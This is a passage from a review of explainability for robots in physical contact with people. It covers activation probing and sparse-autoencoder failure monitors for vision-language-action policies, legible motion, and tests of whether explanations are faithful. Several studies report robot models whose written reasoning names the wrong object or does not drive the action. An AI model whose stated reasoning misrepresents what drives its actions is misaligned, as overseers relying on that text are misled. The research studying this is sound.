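A policy may not use a feature that can be read from its activations. Grant and colleagues could identify the type of instruction from late activations with over 99% accuracy in every language-based model they tested. Yet when they told π0.5, a widely studied VLA, not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

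To find out what the activations control, the researchers recorded them during one task and inserted them while the robot faced another. π0.5 followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated attempts. SmolVLA, a smaller model, did so in only 52.1% of its attempts, so the effect depends on the model's design. A real arm told to put a toy in a bowl stacked blocks instead in all 26 attempts when given activations from a block-stacking task. The reverse swap worked in 18 of 26 attempts.

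Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10–15 cm from its recorded position. Without the inserted activations, the arm went to the object's new position. With them, it went to the old position in all 50 attempts, even when nothing was there. The activations represented a place, not an object, so "reaching for the toy" would have been the wrong explanation.

### Turning features into an explanation of failure

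Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the neurons' activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, with each feature intended to have one meaning. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder in a monitor called MIND. MIND names a feature after a concept, such as "gripper near bowl", only if the concept is true almost every time the feature is active. The researchers then check the name on new recordings.

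They also tested whether the policy uses these features to choose its actions. In OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, they held one motion feature at a high value while the robot ran. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, this raised the share of steps in which the robot moved in the named way from at most 25% to at least 92%.

Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. An onlooker can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active but the one for "gripper near bowl" isn't, MIND reports an early decision to close. This inference is sensible because a policy that had misjudged the position should have represented the gripper as near the bowl.

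MIND raises an alarm when a weighted sum of feature activity gets too high. The difference between the current score s and its average s̄ splits exactly into

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ),

where zⱼ is a measure of a feature's recent activity, z̄ⱼ its average and wⱼ its weight. If the score is 3 above average and "gripper closing next" contributes 2, that feature accounts for two-thirds of the rise. This is an exact explanation of the alarm, but not necessarily of the failure, because a feature can accompany a failure without causing it. On π0.5, the alarm separated failed from successful attempts about as well as one that used all the activations (0.991 against 0.988, where 1 is perfect), with half the false alarms.

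Researchers disagree about how general such features are. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues had classed at most one feature in ten as general and found that most of the rest responded only to particular scenes or recordings. They attribute this to averaging the activations over the whole image and instruction before looking for features. Grant and colleagues' results give this explanation some support, since π0.5's success rate fell from 81% to 3% when they replaced its activations with an averaged reconstruction. But they also found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28–92% of cases, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also warns against assuming that a policy's features separate cleanly. A named feature is therefore good evidence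 when steering it changes the motion, and weak evidence otherwise.

### Does the stated reasoning drive the motion?

Some VLAs write a short plan before they move, and this plan may appear to explain the motion. Researchers can test whether it affects the motion by changing the text and keeping the image the same. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on DeepThinkVLA in ten simulated tabletop tasks, with 600 attempts per condition. It replaced object names in the instruction, the plan or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box".

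| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning raised success from 11.5% to 59.3%, so the text does influence the motion, though it is far from the only cause. When the instruction was correct and the reasoning was wrong, the robot still did the right task in about three-quarters of attempts. Its written reasoning named the wrong object, so anyone relying on that text would have been misled. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5–15 percentage points of normal, but the gap was 38 points.

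These tasks were chosen because the robot can tell what to do only from the wording. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene provides more clues, wrong reasoning lowered success by just 3–6 points.

In Lin and colleagues' driving model, the written reasoning largely determined which direction the model chose but had little effect on the exact path. Replacing the reasoning with an unrelated text cut the model's score for choosing a direction from 72.14% to 11.84%, but raised its average path error only from 1.83 m to 2.00 m. For a robot in contact with a person, speed and force are closer to a path than to a choice of direction.

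Lin and colleagues also trained models to act first and explain afterwards. On simulated manipulation tasks, the success rate was 62.0% without reasoning (a figure from earlier work), 67.1% with reasoning first and 69.2% with the action first. The explanation from the best-performing version therefore can't have influenced the action. Training on explanations still seems to help. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) similarly concludes that reasoning helps when it shapes what the model learns, not because the text is longer or more explicit.

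Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model decided. When people evaluated a leading driving model, better reasoning didn't consistently go with better trajectories. The researchers then trained a policy with rewards for reasoning that matched the scene and followed logically from step to step. This made the policy 1.6 times as responsive to rare situations as a leading model. However, text can match the scene and be logical without being the reason for the action.

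Even a written plan that drives the arm's action may not match the physical outcome, a mismatch that *Do What You Say* (2025) calls a faithfulness gap. For example, a robot might write "place the cup gently" and then put it down hard because its controller is too stiff.

### Results on objects and results on people

In the experiments on internal features and stated reasoning, the policies moved objects or drove cars. The robots handled bowls, blocks, toys and mugs, and none shared a load with a person or guided a person's limb. The features had names such as "bowl grasped" rather than "person pulling back".

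Many VLAs also receive no direct measurement of contact force. The models that Buurmeijer and colleagues studied receive only images, instructions and, in most cases, the robot's joint or hand position. If such a model controlled the robot carrying the panel, the worker's 20 N push could affect the model's commands only through the movement the push caused, so no method could find a "20 N push" feature in the model.

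According to Yu, the evidence on learned policies that touch people comes mostly from single users or small groups and concerns performance rather than explanation. People also adapt to the robot as it adapts to them. A feature that indicates slowing down in one worker might indicate tiredness in another, so researchers would need to test its label on people who weren't in the original recordings, much as Ahmed and colleagues tested their labels on new attempts.

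### Putting the policy inside a readable controller

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by limiting what the policy controls. Suppose a policy sets the panel's damping twice a second, from 40 to 80 N·s/m, and the admittance law computes the motion. With a steady push of 20 N and no other limits, the panel will settle at a speed between 0.25 and 0.5 m/s whatever damping the policy sets. The log can record "Damping raised to 80 N·s/m by the policy", which explains the panel's speed.

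It doesn't explain why the policy chose 80, but that question is now much smaller. The policy has one output with a familiar meaning instead of seven joint torques, so an attribution method returns one set of scores rather than seven. A decision tree would have to copy two choices a second instead of 1,000.

Residual learning is a looser version of the same idea. The policy adds a correction to the command from a conventional controller:

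a = a_model + Δa.

Yu recommends this as a default design because the conventional controller stays stable when the correction is small. The size of the correction also determines how much of the motion the controller can explain. If the admittance law commands 0.5 m/s and the policy subtracts 0.02 m/s, the law explains almost all of the motion. If the policy subtracts 0.25 m/s, the law doesn't explain why the robot is moving at half the commanded speed, which is what the worker wants to know.

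Yu describes how this structure trades flexibility for guarantees. If the policy changes only the damping, engineers can still show that the arm won't feed energy into the contact. A policy that learns the whole pattern of stiffness can do more, but without that guarantee. People change their force and stiffness together when they carry something, so a policy that controls only damping can't fully imitate a human partner. The survey doesn't measure how much this reduces performance.

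The evidence from object manipulation is mixed. *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues, 2019) compared different kinds of output for policies that followed a path, opened a door or wiped a surface. Policies that set the hand's motion and stiffness learned more efficiently, so the structure helped. But the *Wrench-ACT* connector-insertion test showed that slowing a policy down to make its decisions easier to follow can have serious drawbacks.

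Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues generally for readable models in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. An after-the-fact explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation in place of the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users won't know which. The argument is persuasive for controlling force and stiffness, because readable controllers already exist and a wrong explanation could lead someone to push at a bad moment.

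Nobody has a short, readable formula for finding a sleeve in a camera image, so a robot that dresses patients will probably need a large network for perception. That network could determine only where the sleeve should go, while a separate impedance controller controls how hard the arm presses on the patient's shoulder. The controller would have a fixed upper limit on stiffness that a nurse or engineer could look up.

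## Making the motion itself understandable

A nurse can look up a stiffness limit before a session, but a person already in contact with a robot has no time to look anything up and often not enough time to listen to a full sentence. That person can see and feel the robot move, so some researchers plan the motion itself to be informative.

### Inferring the goal and expecting the path

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that people often treat as one. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the robot's goal from the motion so far. Predictability is how well the motion matches what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare legible motion to the careful handwriting people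 use when a stranger has to read it, and predictable motion to the scrawl a friend would expect to find in the writer's diary.

Both properties depend on what the observer thinks the robot is trying to minimise. If that is a cost C, such as path length, the predictability of a path ξ is

exp(−C[ξ]),

so cheaper paths are more predictable. To infer the goal, the observer compares how well each candidate goal G accounts for the path so far:

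P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C[path so far] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).

Here S is the start, Q is where the robot's hand is now, and V_G is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from a given point. P(G) is how likely G seemed before the robot moved. A goal is therefore likely if the path so far is barely a detour on the way to it. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the motion, weighted toward the early part.

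Suppose the arm may be taking the panel to either of two frames, A and B, each 1.0 m from the start. The cost is path length, with a sensitivity of 10 per metre. After 0.5 m of travel, 0.52 m remains to A and 0.70 m to B. The total path would be 1.02 m to A, a detour of 0.02 m, or 1.20 m to B, a detour of 0.20 m. The weights are exp(−10 × 0.02) = 0.819 for A and exp(−10 × 0.20) = 0.135 for B. If both frames seemed equally likely at first, the probability of A is now 0.819/(0.819 + 0.135), or about 0.86.

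### Why a clear path can be a surprising one

If the frames are 0.5 m apart, the panel could have reached that point by heading about 12° to the side of A away from B. The table compares this path with one that goes straight to A and with a much more exaggerated one. The two angled paths are straight for 0.5 m and then turn directly towards A.

| Initial heading | Total path | Probability of A after 0.5 m | Predictability relative to the straight path | Sideways swing |
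|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at A | 1.00 m | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 cm |
| 12° outside A | 1.02 m | 0.86 | 0.82 | 10 cm |
| 45° outside A | 1.24 m | 0.92 | 0.09 | 35 cm |

The slight bend is worthwhile because it makes the goal noticeably clearer and adds only 2 cm of travel. The wide swing makes the goal only slightly clearer than the bend does, and nobody who knew the panel was going to A would expect it. Anyone holding the other end would also have to follow it 35 cm to the side.

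Dragan and Srinivasa found that their optimiser could exaggerate the motion without limit in an example that penalised squared velocity. The formula is based on the assumption that the observer always believes the robot is heading for one of the listed goals, but real people may decide that it is broken or doing something else. The researchers therefore cap the path's total penalty at a value β, which keeps the motion within what they call a trust region.

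Exaggerating a motion doesn't always make its goal clearer. If three goals are in a row, the clearest path to the middle one is the direct path, because a bend either way suggests one of the other goals. Near an obstacle, the legible path may pass closer to it than people expect. If the obstacle is a bystander 0.935 m away, moving 24 cm closer would halve the speed that the separation rule allows.

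### Experiments with observers and partners

The 2014 paper combines the 2013 one with *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), so the three papers are one body of evidence. In its first experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two objects placed close together. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and were scored higher for early correct answers. Legible motion averaged 6.75 and predictable motion 5.73, while random guessing would give 2.5. Other participants rated how well the motion matched what they had imagined. The predictable version scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, though this effect and the one on early answers were both small.

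For HERB, the direct reach didn't match expectations any better than the legible one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, and each imagined a different motion. One expected it to move a single joint at a time, and another expected it to push against the other object. This is a serious problem for the formulas, because they need one cost C and these observers didn't share one.

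A further experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied the cap β from 10 to 320. Legibility rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a motion. They were less confident about the robot's goal when β was 320 than when it was 40, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

Watching a video is much easier than working with a robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each person worked with legible motion, predictable motion and "functional" motion, which only had to reach the cup without a collision.

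When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. There was no difference when the cups were far apart. Legible motion didn't significantly shorten the time to finish the order, partly because some people looked back at the robot to check their guess. Functional motion did worst, but the researchers had deliberately picked its least legible examples.

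Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as the more predictable one, which contradicts the theory. In an online follow-up, 16 people who didn't have to guess the goal chose the predictable motion as closer to their expectations about 70% of the time. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people who find a motion easy to work with persuade themselves that they expected it. Workers' answers about whether a motion was predictable may therefore reflect how useful it was.

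In shared control, the robot has no goal of its own and has to guess the user's. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, designed assistance that shows the user which object the robot has guessed. At each step, the software favours actions that would be likely if the user wanted that object and unlikely if they wanted the most similar alternative. In a simulation with 20 people, participants could identify the robot's guess halfway through in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, 96% with moderate legibility and 99% with strong legibility. Some participants found the strong version too assertive.

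Fifteen other people then steered a real arm towards one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible assistance they used the controls 27% less, but each reach took 12% longer. They steered with a game controller, so none of them felt the bend in the arm's motion. The researchers didn't test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong, and they warn that legible assistance could make such a mistake harder to ignore. Tests with a worker holding a panel should start with that case.

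The study closest to physical interaction is less encouraging. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise an arm that placed shapes in holes and push it towards the right hole when it was going wrong. The arm moved legibly, predictably or misleadingly, depending on the group, but the type of motion had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was needed. With only ten people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. However, people in the legible and predictable groups waited to correct the arm until, on average, only 4–16% of the path was left, when almost any motion makes the goal clear.

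Attention probably matters too. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) studied people who walked up and down a hallway to complete an inspection task while a robot came towards them. As the title indicates, the benefit of legible motion depended on how the robot represented intent and on whether the person was distracted. This is relevant to a worker watching the edge of a panel, who is distracted from the robot.

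Predictability seems to matter to people whom a robot physically carries, though the evidence is indirect. In *Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025), a robot transported 31 people in a mock medical evacuation while 30 others watched. Predictable and consistent behaviour was associated with a stronger feeling of safety, but the experiment varied the robot's speed and whether a person steered it, not how predictable its path was. The people it carried also felt less safe with repetition, so designers can't assume that passengers will get used to it.

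### Plans that match what people expect

The same idea applies to a whole sequence of actions. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, choose the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α · distance(π, expected plan),

where a larger α makes the robot accept more cost to match expectations. They call a plan "explicable" if people can connect its actions with the task. Since nobody can read the expected plan out of a person's head, their software learns from labelled examples which actions people find sensible.

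They tested this in a blocks world, a standard planning problem in which a robot stacks blocks into towers. The blocks looked identical, but some were heavy and took more effort to lift. In one problem, the plan that required the least effort left the heavy block where it was and moved two light blocks on top of it, which took more steps and looked roundabout. The explicable plan moved the heavy block.

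Thirteen people watched videos of both kinds of plan for eight problems. They could connect 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans with building the tower, against 77.8% for the optimal plans. They rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the optimal plans 6.92. The researchers chose problems in which the optimal plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would be smaller in everyday work.

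*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) measured how far a robot's plan was from an explicit model of what people expect. In one test, a delivery robot carried a drink and an electronic device on separate trips, because people would worry about a spill. Nine people found these plans more sensible than carrying both together, but the extra trips made the plans less efficient.

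Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) write in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that a robot can either conform to people's expectations or change them by explaining itself. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that conforming suits situations in which an explanation would overload the person or the robot can't communicate. Contact is often such a situation. But in the blocks-world example, when the robot conforms, the people watching never learn that one block is heavy. If a worker later had to lift that block, the more efficient but odder-looking plan might have served them better.

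### Messages through touch, failed attempts and speed

A worker behind a large panel may not see the arm but can feel it through the panel. The arm could, for example, tug gently towards frame A before it sets off. But the worker may resist. If they hold back with 5 N, an admittance controller with a damping of 40 N·s/m would treat this as a command to move the other way at 0.125 m/s, so the software has to allow for the worker's reaction to the tug.

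Touch can also show what a robot has learned. Someone who twice pushes a robot arm to the left, away from a pillar, can't tell whether the robot has learned to avoid the pillar or always to keep left. Valdivia and colleagues (2023) wrapped a soft inflatable display around a robot arm, and its pressure told the person guiding the arm how uncertain the robot was about the task. People gave better demonstrations in less time than with a visual display. However, a single pressure can't convey what the robot is uncertain about.

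When a robot can't do a task, it can try in a way that shows the problem. In Kwon and colleagues' (2018) method, software searches for the motion that most resembles success while staying within the robot's physical limits. An arm that can't lift a panel might grip it and strain upwards instead of standing still. This is a rare case of motion that conveys a reason, but the attempt has to be clearer than the arm movements that puzzled viewers in Han and Yanco's handover study. If someone is already holding the panel, even a well-designed attempt could jerk it, so the arm should make the attempt before they take hold.

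Surprise is also a physical hazard, because a startled worker may drop the panel or flinch into the arm. Pagliarani and colleagues note that close, fast approaches can startle people involuntarily. The Expectable Motion Unit, from Kirschner and colleagues (2022), uses data on how often people startle at different robot speeds and distances to slow the robot enough to keep the chance of a startle below a chosen level. This makes the motion less likely to alarm people, but it doesn't reveal the robot's goal. Because the separation rule also slows the arm, the worker can't tell by feel which of the two is slowing it.

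### Estimating what people expect

All these methods need to know what people expect, and HERB's observers showed how badly a designer can guess. In October 2026, Pagliarani and colleagues proposed estimating expectations from data. They define predictability as

(1/N) log p_H(ξ | g*, s),

where ξ is the robot's path in N steps, g* its goal, s the situation, and p_H the probability that people would expect that path. To estimate p_H, researchers would ask people to demonstrate the motion they would choose or endorse and fit a statistical model to their demonstrations.

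Corrections then refine the estimate. Each path's probability is multiplied by the chance that a person would let the robot continue without intervening, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose 60% of people demonstrate carrying the panel to the left of a pillar and 40% to the right. When the robot arm carries it, people let 50% of the left-hand carries and 90% of the right-hand ones continue. The products, 0.30 and 0.36, rescale to about 0.45 for the left and 0.55 for the right, so using demonstrations alone would have favored the wrong side.

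This is a sensible way to drop the assumption that everyone shares the robot's cost function, but so far it is only a proposal. Pagliarani and colleagues call both estimates proxies and want researchers to check them against new people and situations, using measures such as surprise and how well people anticipate the robot. Until someone does, it is unclear whether people expect a seven-jointed robot, whose body differs from theirs, to move the way they would choose to move themselves.

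Corrections may be an unreliable measure of predictability, because people don't always correct a robot that is going wrong. In Wang and colleagues' study, the less competent robot would have failed in 48 of 64 trials without correction, and people missed 11.3% of the necessary corrections. This means that about 5 of the roughly 21 motions they left alone failed. (The paper reports a much lower share, 4.1%, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures.) With the more competent robot, people missed only 2.8% of the necessary corrections but interrupted 9.8% of the motions that would have succeeded. The same motion could therefore get a different predictability score depending on the robot's past performance.

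Averaging over steps can also hide the events that matter most. If 999 steps each have a log-likelihood of −1 and one step, a sudden lunge, has −50, the score falls only from −1 to about −1.05. Pagliarani and colleagues recognise the general problem and ask researchers to report rare events separately. As written, the estimate also covers only the path. If the controller stiffens while someone is holding the arm still, the force on their hand can triple without changing the path, and the motion would still count as perfectly predictable.

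### What the robot will do, and why

Readable motion shows what a robot will do but seldom why. A worker who sees the path bend away from frame B can tell that the panel is going to frame A, but not why the arm chose A or why it is moving at half speed. Speed is an especially poor clue, because several causes can slow the panel by the same amount.

People also tend to supply the missing reason themselves. In the tea experiment, the functional motion came from a planner that samples at random, but participants saw intentions in it. One thought the robot "appeared to be searching before selecting a cup", and another said it had "tricked me". A safety filter could cause similar confusion. If the filter turns the panel to keep it away from a bystander, a worker who has learned to read bends in the arm's path as signs of its goal may conclude the arm has switched frames.

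The objection is weaker when a person only needs to know what the robot is going to do. If a robot dressing a patient starts clearly towards the left shoulder, the patient knows which sleeve comes next in time to move. Pagliarani and colleagues want robots to communicate mostly through motion, using lights or words only for what remains unclear. That seems right for goals and timing, but the worker still needs the amber light and its text to learn that the panel is slowing because of a bystander.

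## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

Researchers need separate tests of whether an explanation names the real cause, whether the person understands it, whether they then rely on the robot only when they should, and whether the physical work becomes safer or smoother. A worker who reads "Slowed: person 0.75 m away" on the arm's display may find the message clear and helpful even if it names the wrong cause, leaves them unable to tell what the panel they are carrying will do next, or distracts them from carrying it.

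*A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* (Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods into tests of an explanation's content, effects, timing and faithfulness, which is how accurately it identifies what caused the action. The survey describes the methods but doesn't count how many studies use each one. Its most important warning is that neither people's opinions nor a team's performance can show that an explanation is faithful. A false explanation can even help. If a force limit is slowing the arm but the display gives a bystander as the reason, the worker will still do the right thing and stop pushing harder.

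### Changing the named cause

The most direct way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change the cause it names, keep everything else the same and run the controller again. For the panel, an engineer can take the log from the slowdown, move the recorded bystander from 0.75 m to 1.0 m, keep the push at 20 N and recalculate the speed. If it rises from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s, the message named a real cause. Changing one cause may have no effect if another would also slow the robot, so the engineer should also try removing possible causes together.

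A rerun tests only one moment, but Wachowiak and colleagues describe two checks, developed by Dasgupta and colleagues for prediction models, that could use the whole log. One of them, consistency, is how often cases with the same explanation have the same output. Suppose the display gave a person 0.75 m away as the reason for slowing at 200 moments, and the panel moved at 0.25 m/s in 180 of them. If it moved more slowly in the other 20, something else was also slowing it.

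An explanation is sufficient if other cases that fit it have the same output. If the log contains moments when a person stood 0.75 m away but the panel moved at full speed because it was heading away from them, the message should refer to a "person ahead", not just a person nearby.

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested explanations of a real car's behaviour by changing the suspected causes. They rebuilt the last stage of a learned motion planner so that it chose trajectories using only labelled concepts, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle". The car kept braking beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. But a display of the concepts showed "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaking just before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone,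 the car still braked in the same place.

This rules out the cone but doesn't fully confirm the explanation, because there was no stopped vehicle to remove. A stricter test would set the concept labelled "Approaching stopped vehicle" to zero inside the network and check whether the planner still chose to brake. The label may also be wrong. On data the network hadn't trained on, its precision averaged 23%, so most of the concepts it reported were wrong. Even if the planner did act on this concept, the concept could respond to something other than stopped vehicles.

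Researchers can check what a robot says it will do against its planned motion. *CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025) presents software that turns a camera image and a planned trajectory into spoken sentences for a person the robot is about to wash, shave or feed. The researchers wrote a full description of each planned motion, and a language model estimated the probability that each sentence followed from that description. CoRI's sentences averaged 0.95 on all three tasks. Scripted sentences that named only the body part the robot was moving towards averaged between 0.69 and 0.88. This test catches false claims but not omissions, so a sentence as vague as "I am going to move" would probably score well.

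### Asking people to predict

Researchers can test understanding by asking people to predict what the robot would do in a new situation, which is called forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, people see the robot's action and say what would have to change for it to act differently. For example, a worker might predict how the panel's speed would change if the bystander stepped back 10 cm, or say what would bring the panel back to full speed. The display shouldn't already have given the answer, because then the question would test only whether the worker read it.

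Gebellí, Ros and colleagues (2024) separate how many aspects of a robot a person knows about from how accurate that knowledge is. A worker who knows only that the arm slows near people has accurate knowledge but couldn't explain why it slows when nobody is there. They also measure how well people feel they understand the robot, and this data is much easier to collect. The 16 participants in *CoRI*, for example, rated their confidence in predicting the robot's next action, but their ratings don't show whether they could predict it.

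*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a 2022 review of 97 papers with user studies, lists users' sense that they understand separately from their understanding as measured by tests. *Measuring User Understanding in Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Gebellí, Pramanick and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of users' understanding of robots.

The clearest evidence that the two can differ comes from a study in a rehabilitation unit. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants for five weeks while a robot patrolled patients' rooms and sent alerts about falls and closed doors. Staff answered six multiple-choice questions, such as what the robot does after it finds a closed door, and rated how sure they were of each answer. The table shows the average scores, from 0 to 1, for the 19 people who answered both before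 and after a tutorial.

| Topic | Tested understanding | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Explained in the tutorial | 0.13 before, 0.42 after | 0.14 before, 0.53 after |
| Not explained | 0.24 before, 0.30 after | 0.16 before, 0.41 after |

The tutorial made people feel that they understood topics it hadn't covered, but their test scores on those topics rose only slightly, and the rise wasn't significant. People who had spent more hours logged in to the robot's app also felt they understood the robot better, but they scored worse on topics they had had no way to learn about (a correlation of −0.40). That result is less solid than it looks, because it uses 67 questionnaires, many from the same people. Still, anyone who works beside a robot arm every day will probably come to feel that they understand it, whether or not it explains anything.

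### Relying on a robot that may be wrong

A good explanation should make people rely on a robot more when it is right and less when it is wrong, so a test needs both situations. Suppose the panel slows 20 times, 10 times because a person is in the way and 10 times because the scanner has misidentified a trolley as a person. Each time, the worker can wait or report a fault.

| Display | Waits when a person is there | Waits when it is a trolley |
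|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Explanation A | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Explanation B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Explanation A works because it helps the worker spot the scanner's mistakes. Explanation B makes the worker trust the robot more but leaves them worse at spotting mistakes than they were without an explanation. B might well score higher than A on a questionnaire about trust.

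*CE-MRS* (2024) tests for something similar in plans for teams of robots. People judge whether the data behind a plan are valid, both before and after they see explanations, and the researchers count the errors that remain uncorrected.

Many other studies rely on ratings. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), 30 people watched a mobile robot, and their trust in it rose by 16.7% when it explained itself. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) uses 14 questionnaire items on trust and seven on the quality of the explanations. These ratings are worth having, but they can rise for reasons other than an explanation being true or useful.

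*A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation* (2024) found that people who considered a robot's explanations useful also trusted it more. The robot's perceived warmth accounted for about a third of the link with cognitive trust, which is based on judgement rather than emotion, but a robot can seem warm even if its force sensor is faulty. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which justifications reduced the loss of trust after a robot's failures when the consequences were minor, although they didn't make the robot more reliable.

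Two studies appear to have conflicting results on whether explanations have any effect. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022), 92 people watched clips of two simulated robots playing a complicated version of noughts and crosses. In two of the three groups, one robot gave reasons for its moves while the other only announced them. The explanations didn't significantly change how competent, intelligent or safe people thought the robot was, but they made it seem livelier and more human-like.

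In the driving study, an explanation changed what the safety driver did. The car always stopped for a cyclist, but the displayed explanation put the probability of "Close to cyclist" below 1%. After noticing this, the driver began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. Kenny and colleagues later found that the planner had ignored the cyclist and chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate set of safety rules had stopped the car, so the driver was right to be cautious.

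That behaviour came from one professional driver on a closed site. The study's 120 online participants didn't drive, but rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken beliefs. Those who had seen the real explanations agreed less than those who had seen generic ones (3.37 against 5.46). This is good evidence that explanations can correct a belief, but not that they change what most people do.

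The two results are compatible. In the board game, both robots used the same learned program, so they were equally competent, and people would have been wrong to rate the explaining robot higher. Its explanations also came from 12 hand-written rules applied after the program had chosen a move, so they may not have matched how the program made the choice. The car's display, by contrast, revealed a fault that the driver couldn't see from the car's behaviour.

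### Trials with real contact

For physical interaction, researchers also need to measure the effects on the work and on the person's body. They can record contact force, how often someone stops or corrects the robot, signs of startle, and task time. *Understandable Robots* (2022) suggests also measuring how long the person and the robot each stand idle and how long both are active at once. If carrying an object takes 40 seconds and the worker stands reading the display for 6 of them, the worker is idle for 15% of the task.

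*Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020), a review of robots and other embodied agents, found that about half the papers it analysed reported more efficient teams when the agent explained itself, while the other half found no difference. The review suggests that the time people spend taking in an explanation may cancel out the time it saves.

Few trials of explanations involve real contact. Khanna and colleagues had 55 people fill a shelf with a two-armed robot that was designed to fail on nine of 16 objects. Depending on the condition, the robot said only what it couldn't do, also gave the cause, or gave both the cause and the last step that had worked. Then the person handed it the object, took the object from it or finished the job. Whether people resolved a failure depended on the type of failure as well as the level of explanation. The researchers started timing only when the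 robot had finished speaking, so their measure of speed left out the time spent listening, which matters to a worker who is holding a panel.

In *CoRI*'s user study, a robot moved a cloth or a mock razor along participants' arms and fed them with a spoon. The participants felt they understood the robot better with CoRI's sentences than with scripted ones or silence. The study didn't measure comfort, trust or perceived safety, which Wang and colleagues say still need testing.

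An older experiment suggests that those measures could produce a different result. In *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013), a robot wiped the forearms of 56 people with an average force of 2.44 N. It told half of them about the touch beforehand and the other half afterwards. People who were warned reported more arousal and less positive feeling, and had a stronger preference for the robot not to touch them, although the researchers had expected the warning to help.

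Chen and colleagues suspect that the voice startled people and that the robot arm's slow approach was already enough of a warning. Skin conductance, which rises with arousal, is consistent with this. It rose at the robot's first action, whether speech or movement, and again during contact in every condition. The stated purpose also affected how people felt about the same motion. Ten would have preferred no touch when the robot said it was comforting them, compared with one when it said it was cleaning their arm.

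Both experiments tested announcements of what the robot was doing, not explanations of why it applied a force or changed speed. A designer might add a spoken warning before every touch after reading only *CoRI*, or remove all such warnings after reading only about Chen's experiment. The next trial should measure understanding and startle in the same people.

No published trial appears to have tested whether explaining a robot's motion changes how hard a person pushes while the two share a load. The force is not difficult to record. *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2025) categorised people's behaviour partly by how hard they pulled, and followed how it changed with repetition. People who share loads with robots also have reason to ask about the robot's speed. In *Leveraging Passive Compliance of Soft Robotics for Physical Human-Robot Collaborative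 Manipulation* (2025), more than 60% of participants said the robot carrying an object with them moved more slowly than they would have liked.

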